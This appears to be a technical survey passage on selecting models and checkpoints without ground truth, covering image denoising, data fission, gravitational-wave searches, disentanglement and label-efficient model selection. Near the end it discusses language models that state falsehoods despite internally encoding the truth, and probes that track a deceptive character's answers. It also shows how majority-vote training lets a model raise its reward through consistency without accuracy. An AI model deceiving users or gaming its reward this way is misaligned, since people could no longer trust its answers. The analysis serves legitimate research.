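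They attribute such failures to Poisson noise being stronger in brighter pixels. That alone cannot change which checkpoint has the lowest expected score, because the noise in a fixed set of pixels adds the same amount to every checkpoint's expected score. It could still make the score more erratic, or the few held-out pixels may have been unrepresentative.

### Colour channels and added noise

Huang and colleagues also tested two substitutes for a second picture that keep every pixel in training. They call such a substitute a pseudo-reference.

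One rule uses the similarity between the red, green and blue channels of a photograph. It finds the two noisy channels that differ least, then compares the reconstruction of one with the noisy version of the other at every checkpoint. This requires no change to training and almost no computation, but it assumes that the channels show similar content and have largely independent noise. The result can depend heavily on which channels are compared. On one photograph, comparing the reconstructed red channel with the noisy green one gave a picture with 21.2 dB after 2,373 iterations. Comparing it with the noisy blue channel would have stopped the run after 32 iterations, at 15.1 dB.

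The other substitute starts by adding two independent sets of artificial noise to the photograph $y$:

$$y^{(1)} = y + \zeta_1, \qquad y^{(2)} = y + \zeta_2.$$

The network learns to reproduce both $y$ and $y^{(1)}$ through separate outputs, so it needs twice as many output channels. The rule compares the output for $y^{(1)}$ with $y^{(2)}$. The network also has to train on the extra noise, which can interfere with the reconstruction if it is too strong.

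Neither substitute is fully independent of the training data. Let $s$ be the noise that the training and test pictures share. The expected score is the squared distance to $x + s$ plus a constant, so the picture closest to this partly noisy target scores lowest.

A simple model shows how much harm this does. Suppose that late in training the reconstruction has copied a fraction $\beta$ of all the noise, both the shared noise with power $S$ and the unshared noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. The test picture has independent noise of the same variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ in place of the unshared part. The expected score is then lowest at

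$$\beta^\star = \frac{S}{S + \sigma_\eta^2}.$$

If the training and test pictures share no noise, the rule stops training before the network copies any noise. If they share all of it, the two pictures are identical, and training continues until the network has copied all the noise. If the shared noise has a tenth the power of the unshared noise, training stops when the network has copied one eleventh of the noise. The excess squared error is then $\sigma_\eta^2/110$, less than 1% of the unshared variance, so even an imperfect substitute can work well.

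In the method with artificial noise, the shared part is all the original noise. By the same formula, if the artificial noise is as strong as the original, the squared error would be lowest when the network has copied half the noise. For colour photographs, Huang and colleagues therefore use a different score, the average squared frequency of the difference between the extra output and $y^{(2)}$. This score tends to rise while the network learns detail and fall once the network starts fitting noise, so they stop at its peak. They describe it as a diagnostic of training, not an estimate of the error.

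The next table gives the average regret in decibels on three sets of colour photographs. Urban100 contains city scenes with many fine, regular structures. All three rules chose from the same checkpoints, so the differences come only from the rules.

| Photographs | Noise | Running variance | Colour channels | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban100 | Gaussian | 2.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Urban100 | Poisson | 2.94 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
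| Urban100 | Impulse | 3.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CBSD68 | Gaussian | 1.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Set14 | Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The rules based on a reference lost much less than the running-variance rule, especially on Urban100, but did not always come close to the oracle. When 70% of the pixels were missing and the rest had Gaussian noise, the colour rule lost 2.22 dB on ten city photographs, while the running-variance rule lost 3.21 dB.

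### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

For Gaussian noise of known variance, SURE can replace the second copy. Ghosh and colleagues note that statisticians have long used this estimate for choosing models and tuning parameters. The earlier formula was for the posterior mean. For any sufficiently smooth denoiser $f$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SURE} = \frac1n\lVert f(y) - y \rVert^2 - \sigma^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial y_i}(y).$$

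The sum of derivatives, called the divergence, measures how strongly each output pixel follows the noise in its own input pixel. It corrects for the drop in misfit that comes from copying the noise. A denoiser that returns the noisy picture unchanged has zero misfit, but every derivative is 1, so SURE equals $-\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^2 = \sigma^2$, its true error. If the denoiser returns a blank picture instead, the divergence is zero and SURE equals $\lVert y \rVert^2/n - \sigma^2$, which on average is the power of the lost signal.

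Calculating every derivative of a large network would be slow. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) uses a common approximation with random noise $g$ of variance 1 and a small number $\epsilon$:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial y_i}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\, g^{\top}\big(f(y + \epsilon g) - f(y)\big).$$

This approximation takes one extra run of the denoiser, which requires little computation for a network with fixed weights. It requires much more when the model trains on the picture it restores, because $f$ then includes the whole training process, and each approximation would need another training run on a slightly altered picture. Keeping the weights fixed would leave out the noisy picture's effect on them. In deep image prior, the noisy picture affects the output only through the weights, so with fixed weights the divergence would be zero and SURE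 would be the training loss minus a constant.

The estimate also depends on having the right noise level. An error in the assumed variance shifts the comparison between two denoisers by twice that error times the difference in their average derivatives. Suppose the average derivatives are 0.033 and 0.053, and the user assumes a noise standard deviation of 55 when it is really 50. The assumed variance is then too high by 525, which shifts the comparison by $2 \times 525 \times 0.02 = 21$ in favour of the smoother picture, a quarter of the mean squared error on House. If the noise is correlated between pixels, the user needs its full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, because the divergence term becomes $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,\partial f/\partial y)$ (*Learning to Recorrupt*, 2026).

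SURE may not choose well on a single picture, even with the correct variance. Huang and colleagues used SURE with the true noise level to decide when to stop deep image prior, and it lost an average of 1.16 dB on a selection of photographs with Gaussian noise, compared with 0.17 dB for the colour rule. They explain that SURE is reliable on average over many noise realisations but can vary a great deal within one run.

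One way to avoid needing the noise level is to use denoisers whose divergence is zero. If no output pixel depends on the same pixel in the input, the expected misfit equals the true error plus $\sigma^2$, just as with an independent copy. The training data can then serve as test data too. The disadvantage is that the denoiser ignores the most informative measurement of each pixel. Tachella, Davies and Jacques (2024), in *UNSURE*, relax this restriction and require only that the divergence is zero on average. If $M$ is the lowest possible mean squared error with a known noise level, the best denoiser of this kind has the error

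$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{1 - M/\sigma^2} - 1\right).$$

With $\sigma = 50$ and $M = 83$, this is about 86, so not knowing the noise level would lose only 0.15 dB. But the method fails on signals that themselves look like Gaussian noise, and returns a blank picture.

Sometimes even the type of noise is unknown. *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (Nocerino, Colantoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with ten families of corruption, including stripes and isolated wrong pixels. The method describes each noisy image by 13 statistics and uses the denoiser that worked best on the most similar calibration image.

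In three of their four collections of denoisers, this recovered 43 to 66% of the gain an oracle would have had over always using the best overall denoiser. It needed one denoising per image. Seven other scores, including SURE, required running every candidate and recovered less in all four collections. But the calibration uses clean photographs, and the method did worse than the best overall denoiser on images with real camera noise that were unlike any calibration image.

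### Splitting one measurement with added noise

Artificial noise can also produce two fully independent copies from one picture. *Data fission* (2021) introduced the general idea of splitting a single observation into two parts that together reproduce it, when neither part is sufficient alone. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the user draws new noise $w$ with the same variance and, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, computes

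$$y^+ = y + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\; w, \qquad y^- = y - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\; w.$$

The original noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the covariance between the two copies, and the artificial noise subtracts $\sigma^2$ because it enters them with opposite signs. The covariance is therefore zero, so for Gaussian noise the copies are independent given the clean picture. The user reconstructs the picture from $y^-$ and tests the result on $y^+$.

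The drawback is that both copies are noisier than the original. Their variances are $\sigma^2/\alpha$ for $y^-$ and $\sigma^2/(1-\alpha)$ for $y^+$, so $\alpha$ is the share of the information that goes into the reconstruction. For an original noise level of 50, the standard deviations are as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Noise in $y^-$, used for the reconstruction | Noise in $y^+$, used for the test |
|---|---|---|
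| 0.1 | 158 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 71 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 158 |

The test therefore shows which model is best at a higher noise level than that of the user's data. In the earlier one-pixel example, with a noise variance of 0.25, the model with an assumed signal variance of 3 had a slightly lower error than the one with 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the noise variance in $y^-$ rises to 0.5 and the order reverses, with errors of 0.388 for the first model and 0.375 for the second. To keep the original order, $\alpha$ would have to be above 0.75.

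Like SURE, this split needs the noise variance, as Tachella and colleagues point out for methods of this kind. If the artificial noise is too weak, the copies share some of the original noise, and the test favours runs that reproduce it. If the artificial noise is too strong, the test favours pictures that are too smooth.

Some published versions add noise only to the training copy and test on the original data, so the two parts are correlated. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that for Gaussian data, these correlated parts carry the same information as independent parts, which are easier to use.

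Assigning each photon at random to one of two pictures splits the photon counts without adding noise. The two counts are independent if the original count has a Poisson distribution. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) extends this to other distributions and to more than two parts.

### Bayesian cross-validation

Sprunck and colleagues use fission to test how well a model predicts one part of a single picture, $y^+$, from the other, $y^-$, much as the conditional marginal likelihood does. For each of $K$ random splits, they draw $N$ pictures from the model's posterior given $y^-$ and check how well these agree with $y^+$. They average over the splits to reduce the effect of any one draw of artificial noise.

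Their likelihood-based score averages $\log p(y^+ \mid x)$ over the sampled pictures. If $A$ is the measurement operator, such as a blur, then for Gaussian noise this amounts to finding the model with the smallest

$$\Phi^1 = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert y_k^+ - A x_{k,n} \rVert^2.$$

They tested it on a choice between five blur kernels, which describe how a camera spreads each point of light, and deliberately made the kernels as similar as possible. They blurred three photographs with each kernel, added noise, and computed the score for each candidate kernel using ten splits and 100 samples per split. The score identified the correct kernel for 13 of the 15 blurred images (86.7%), and for all five kernels when averaged over the three photographs. Two versions of an older method based on residuals were correct for 40% and 46.7% of the individual images, and for 40% and 60%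 of the kernels when the photographs were pooled.

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the score clearly works, but the samples are small. Thirteen correct choices out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 60 to 98%. In another test, the score ranked three models for denoising galaxy images in the same order as the true PSNR and an estimate of the marginal likelihood did.

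The score can still favour models that are too confident. The average squared distance to posterior samples is the error of the posterior mean plus the spread of the samples around it, so a model can improve its score by reducing the spread. The table shows this for the one-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.5$. It omits the noise in $y^+$, which is the same for every model.

| Modelled signal variance | Error of the posterior mean | Spread of the samples | Total |
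|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.760 |

The model that assumes too little signal variance has the best total, although the correct model gives the best reconstruction. Comparing only the mean of the samples with $y^+$ would avoid this. So would using the logarithm of the average likelihood, $\log p(y^+ \mid y^-)$, but Sprunck and colleagues chose the average log-likelihood because it is numerically much more stable.

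For measurements that miss much of the image, they propose a posterior-based score instead, which compares pictures sampled from $y^-$ with pictures sampled from $y^+$:

$$\Phi^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \rho(x^-) - \rho(x^+) \rVert.$$

Here $\rho$ converts an image into neural network features, so that the distance reflects visible differences. If the prior does not suit the image, it tends to add different false details to the two copies, especially when one is much noisier than the other. For this reason, the tests on photographs used $\alpha = 0.1$.

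They applied this score to a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces. They set a threshold above the scores of 95% of suitable face images, then tested whether unsuitable images scored above it. Images of bedrooms, dogs and general scenes always did. Faces in works of art, which differ less from the training photographs, were harder to detect, and the detection rate depended on the blur.

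| Blur width | Detected faces from works of art (%) | Detected strongly different images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 100 |
| 2 | 73 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 100 |

Heavy blur removes the fine detail that would show the mismatch. It also makes samples from a suitable model vary more, for instance in whether a mouth is open or closed, so disagreement between samples no longer clearly indicates a bad prior.

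Samples can agree with each other and still be wrong. A model that produced the same face for every measurement would have a perfect posterior-based score of zero. Its likelihood-based score would be poor, because that face would not match the data, so it makes sense to compute both scores.

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the copy $y^-$ becomes pure noise and $y^+$ approaches the original data. Sprunck and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, $p(y^+ \mid y^-)$ then approaches the marginal likelihood $p(y)$. A small $\alpha$ distinguishes between models better in their Gaussian example but needs more samples for a reliable estimate. A larger $\alpha$ gives the model more information before the test, which makes the calculation easier and reduces the influence of the prior.

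For one image in the face experiment, ten splits required 210 posterior samples. On a single older graphics card, this took about 5 minutes with one sampling method and 30 minutes with another, far less than standard methods for computing the marginal likelihood would take. But the networks were already trained, so each new split required only new samples.

A run trained on the photograph has to be repeated from scratch on $y^-$, because otherwise it would have seen the noise in the test copy. Five House runs with ten splits each would require 50 trainings of 6 to 100 hours each. A random start that works well on $y^-$ may not work well on $y$, so fission is better suited to choosing a type of model than a particular random start.

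The user could keep the runs trained on $y^-$ and set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which would raise the noise in the training copy only from 50 to 53. But the test copy would then have noise of 158, and the random error in comparing two runs that differ by 1 brightness level would be about 1.2, three times the difference in mean squared error between the best and worst House runs.

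## Selection without ground truth in other kinds of unsupervised learning

A second noisy picture is a good test because its noise is independent of the first's. Gravitational-wave searches have the same advantage, since two distant detectors record each event with independent noise. Most other kinds of unsupervised learning have no second measurement, so researchers choose among runs by the training loss, by some property of the trained network, or by how well the runs agree.

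### Two detectors and ten runs

Events such as black hole mergers produce gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. The LIGO observatory measures them at two US sites 3,000 km apart. The usual search compares the data with calculated waveforms, so it can miss sources that nobody knows how to model. *Template-free search for gravitational wave events using coincident anomaly detection* (Ratner, 2026) trains a search without waveforms or labels. A small neural network processes the data from each site separately and estimates the probability of an event in each 50-millisecond window. The loss rewards agreement between the two outputs beyond what would occur by chance. A passing wave can produce such agreement, unlike independent local noise.

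The training data contained 100 simulated signals and 50,000 windows of real background noise. Training often got stuck in a poor local optimum, so Ratner trained the network 10 times, or 20 times when signals were ten times rarer. In one set of 10 runs, five failed to converge.

The run with the lowest loss was not always the best detector. One reason is that the network had three outputs, each trained with a different form of the loss. The total loss averages over all three, but a user needs only one good output. The loss also differs from the performance measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC). Precision is the share of reported events that are real, and recall is the share of real events that the detector reports.

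Precision and recall normally require labels, but both can be estimated without them because the detectors are independent. If the network flags a fraction $a$ of $N$ noise windows at each site, the two sites should agree by chance about $a^2N$ times. In an example from Ratner, the search finds 100 coincidences among 25,000 windows where chance would produce 50, so about half of the 100 are real and the precision is about 50%. The total number of real events is unknown, so recall can be estimated only up to a constant factor, but this factor is the same for all runs on the same data and doesn't affect their ranking. Repeating the estimate at many thresholds gives an unsupervised version of the AUC.

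Among the five runs that converged, this score correlated much more strongly with the true AUC than the loss did. Ratner used it to choose both the run and the output. For one type of signal, the chosen network had a true AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a network trained with labels. However, the comparison covers only five runs, and the data contained no glitches, which are brief disturbances that occur in real detectors. A disturbance that reached both sites together would count as an event in both the loss and the unsupervised AUC.

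### Optimising a score and selecting by it

The loss and the unsupervised AUC both measure coincidences, but training optimised only the loss. The AUC estimate takes a lot of computation and is not directly differentiable, so Ratner used it only after training.

We can write a run's training score as $S = Q + M$, where $Q$ is the run's quality and $M$ is everything else that raises the score. By the best-of-$n$ formula given earlier, choosing the best of ten finished runs by $S$ picks a run about 1.5 standard deviations above the average score. Training selects for a high $S$ much more strongly, because it makes thousands of small changes, each meant to improve $S$ through either $Q$ or $M$. Once $Q$ approaches the model's maximum, further gains have to come from $M$. The finished runs may then have similar quality and differ mainly in $M$.

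If $Q$ and $M$ are independent among finished runs, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_M$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_M^2}}.$$

This is 0.71 when the two standard deviations are equal, but only 0.20 when $\sigma_Q$ is a fifth of $\sigma_M$. In the extreme case, training brings every run to the same value of $S$, and the score cannot rank the runs even if their quality still varies.

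A separate score $T = Q + N$ played no part in training, so training did not directly push its error $N$ upward. If $N$ is independent of $Q$ and has a standard deviation half of $\sigma_M$, the correlation in the second case is 0.37 instead of 0.20. This advantage disappears if $N$ and $M$ are largely the same error, or if researchers train on $T$. It also shrinks if they use $T$ to search through thousands of runs and settings, because a long search will find some with a large $N$.

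A score can also have large errors of its own, even if nobody has trained on it.

### Choosing checkpoints by the geometry of a network

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, looked for checkpoints of an image classifier that would work well on images unlike its training data. They assumed a user has no labels for the new images, but their scores use the class labels of the original images.

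For each class, a graph connects images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. One score, torsion, is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the connections. It measures how tangled the whole graph is, and lower values should be better. The other score, curvature, measures how much the neighbourhoods of connected images overlap, and higher values should be better. GeoScore combines the two by standardising each across the checkpoints of a run and subtracting curvature from torsion.

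| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Epoch | Accuracy on the new images | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 199 | 0.8975 | 0 |
| Lowest torsion | 199 | 0.8975 | 0 |
| Lowest GeoScore | 160 | 0.8625 | 3.5 |
| Highest curvature | 60 | 0.7125 | 18.5 |

Selecting by torsion gave the same checkpoint as the oracle, epoch 199, but this appears to be the end of the run. Keeping the last checkpoint would have done just as well without computing torsion. In a harder test with a different set of images, the best checkpoint was at epoch 40. Selecting by torsion gave epoch 20 and the other two scores gave epoch 60, all only about half a percentage point worse than the best checkpoint.

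Across checkpoints, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. Choosing by curvature lost 18.5 points despite the 0.68 correlation. Much of such a correlation can come from training progress, as with the bound and PSNR on House. Two simpler measures correlated more strongly with accuracy than torsion did: the average length of the feature vectors (−0.91) and how unevenly they spread over different directions (0.93).

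Without labels for the new images, a user could not have known that torsion would work better than curvature. Combining the two scores worked better than using curvature alone but worse than using torsion alone.

### Disentangled representations

Pictures of a simple object may differ in its position, size and colour. A disentangled representation stores each of these factors in a separate latent variable. Researchers often try to learn one without labels by training variational autoencoders, usually with a modified penalty. These are neural networks that maximise a lower bound on the likelihood.

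Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the data alone cannot identify such a representation. Suppose that position $z_1$ and size $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Another model could store

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent standard normal variables, and an adjusted decoder turns them into the same pictures. The two models have the same likelihood, but in the second one both variables change whenever the position changes. The theorem also covers other distributions of independent latent variables. Finding the right representation therefore requires assumptions about the model and the data.

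Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random starts and seven data sets. They measured disentanglement with six metrics that require the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in these scores, and the method and setting together explained 59%. The random start accounted for the remaining 41%. Using a perfect score to choose among ten restarts would therefore gain about one standard deviation of the whole collection ($1.54 \times \sqrt{0.41}$), so restarts matter far more here than they did on House.

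The lower bound, the reconstruction error, the KL term and a measure of dependence between latent variables showed no consistent correlation with disentanglement, so they could not be used to pick out the good restarts. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on labelled data and using them elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials with the same data and metric, 59.3% with different data, and 54.9% when both the data and the metric were different. Even with a good setting, the user still has to choose among 50 random starts.

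*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that metrics based on the true factors do not always agree on which models are disentangled, so the best choice can be uncertain even with ground truth.

### Agreement between restarts

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing restarts with each other. They expect disentangled runs to find the same factors and entangled runs to mix them differently. They base this on earlier theory that attributes disentanglement to design and training details of variational autoencoders. These details can favour one representation even when the likelihood does not.

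The Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking score compares each latent variable in one run with each in another, ignoring their order and sign. It is high when each variable has a single strong match. For each variable, the method squares the strongest similarity and divides it by the sum of that variable's similarities. It then averages the results over the informative variables of both runs. A run's final score is the median over its comparisons.

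Two runs that both store position and size separately would score 1. If one run stores $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead, every correlation between a variable in one run and a variable in the other is about 0.71, and the score falls to $0.5/1.41 \approx 0.35$.

Duan and colleagues tested the score on 5,400 models. Its average rank correlation with the metrics based on true factors was 0.54 among restarts with the same settings and 0.60 among models across all settings. The metrics correlated with each other at 0.67, so 0.60 is a good result. In one test, five comparisons per model gave a correlation of 0.51, and 45 gave 0.61. The score also had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers that used the representations. All of the score's correlations except the 0.54 include differences between settings, so they may overstate how well it ranks restarts alone.

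A single good run among bad ones would get a low score because no other run would resemble it. Duan and colleagues also warn that models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than those that learn them all. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses agreement more cautiously, applying a similar score to five restarts per setting to choose the learning rate and the sparsity. This requires only that good settings produce more consistent runs.

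### When runs share an error

Two runs that stored the same mixture, $u_1$ and $u_2$, would also score 1. Agreement between runs cannot reveal an error they share, just as the running variance cannot detect fine texture missing from every reconstruction. Restarts are especially likely to share errors because they use the same data, model and objective.

Disagreement between restarts can be misleading too. Sparse autoencoders describe the internal activity of a language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, much as the House model describes a patch. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in another restart when the dictionary contained 512 features, but 54.5% did when it contained 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features and cites about 30% for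 large ones. Choosing by agreement would therefore favour small dictionaries, whether or not they describe the language model well.

A feature with no match in another run is not necessarily a mistake. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual features may rarely recur across runs even when the space they span together does. In that case, different restarts describe the same activity with different sets of features. A score that compares features one by one treats this as disagreement, but comparing the spaces would show that the runs agree.

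### Searching a language model for truth

A language model may produce a false statement even if its internal activity contains the information that the statement is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract this information without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. A small classifier, or probe, reads the language model's internal activity and gives the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two versions are true. The loss for one question is

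$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second prevents the probe from always outputting 50%. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five language models and ten data sets. Asking the language models directly gave 67.2% accuracy, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one language model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss does not determine which of a probe's two outputs means "true", so for simplicity Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test data.

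The loss also does not determine what the probe detects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. If a property has the value $h$, which is 0 or 1, set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The first term is then $(h-h)^2 = 0$, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is zero. If a probe could read from the activity whether a question contains an even number of letters, it could reach the same loss as a probe that detects whether the answer is true.

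This happened in their experiments. They took questions about whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the 50 restarts identified the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt described a character, Alice, who deliberately gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the restarts predicted Alice's answers for companies, while the others mostly gave the correct ones. These probes differed only in their random starts, and both kinds can in principle reach the same loss.

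The lowest loss can identify the most prominent property instead of the true one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that a probe can easily be both confident and consistent when it uses a property that differs greatly between the two versions of a question. The paper removes unwanted properties from the activity before training, which requires a way to find them first.

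Agreement between different methods does not solve the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which ignores the consistency rule. The two agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of yes-or-no questions. Higher agreement means they tend to make the same mistakes, so a user learns little from running the second method.

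Burns and colleagues' results suggest that truth is often prominent in ordinary data sets, but Farquhar and colleagues show that a user without labels cannot tell which data sets are exceptions. They expect later methods to have similar problems, since a language model may represent the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They also acknowledge that a probe that seems to track a character's opinion may be detecting something simpler, such as whether two words in the prompt match.

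### Training on the majority vote

A user can ask a language model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, which uses agreement only for selection. A developer can also train the model on agreement by rewarding each answer that matches the majority. This training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the model can increase its reward by becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate.

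An example with invented numbers shows how accuracy can rise at first and then fall. On 70% of the questions, the model's most common answer is correct and makes up 60% of its answers to each question. On the other 30%, the most common answer is wrong and makes up 40%, while the correct one makes up 30%. Suppose the model first becomes consistent on the questions where its most common answer already has the larger share, and only later on the others.

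| Stage of training | Answers that match the majority (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 54 | 51 |
| Consistent where the majority is correct | 82 | 79 |
| Consistent on every question | 100 | 70 |
| The same answer to every question | 100 | Near 0 |

The reward rises from 54% to 100%, so choosing a checkpoint by the reward would miss the most accurate one. A vote before any training would already have reached the 70% accuracy in the third row. In a real language model, training on one question can improve the answers to others, so training may do better than this. But a model that gives the same answer whatever the question, as in the last row, would still get a perfect reward because its answers always agree.

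Agreement among the answers was informative at the start because the model had not yet been trained to increase it. After training, agreement is high whether the answers are right or wrong. A small set of questions with known answers would reveal the fall in accuracy from 79% to 70%, as long as nobody trains on them.

### Buying a few labels

Labels take time and money to collect, but choosing between models requires fewer of them than training does. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, disagree on 10% of them, and differ in accuracy by 2 percentage points. If a user labels randomly chosen questions, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 1,000 labels. Questions on which the models agree don't help show which is better, so the user can label only those on which they disagree. The better model is right on 60% of these, and about 100 labels are enough to reach the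 same threshold.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to large collections of classifiers. Its method, CODA, uses the consensus of all the models as provisional labels. From these it estimates how often each model confuses one category with another, and then how likely each model is to be the best. CODA selects the example whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels it, and CODA updates its estimates and repeats the process.

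Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. It found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on over 80% of them. They report that CODA needed upwards of 70% fewer labels than the previous best method. It had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the 26 tasks.

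Without labels, the consensus alone matched or beat earlier label-free methods on 20 tasks. It could still be badly wrong, with large regret in percentage points on five of the harder cases.

| Task | No labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | 11.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 6.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
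| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 5.0 | 0.4 | 56.0 |

In the first three tasks, 50 labels corrected most of the error in the consensus. On CoLA, CODA had almost found the best model after 50 labels but later switched to one that gave the same answer for every sentence. The data contained many more examples of one category than of the other, and CODA underestimated the imbalance. A similar imbalance caused the poor result on toxic comments.

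A small random sample of labels would guard against such a failure. If two models differ in accuracy by 56 percentage points, 30 randomly chosen labels would almost certainly show which is better. These labels should stay separate from the ones collected for CODA, because CODA is designed to pick unusual examples, and simple accuracy on those can be misleading.
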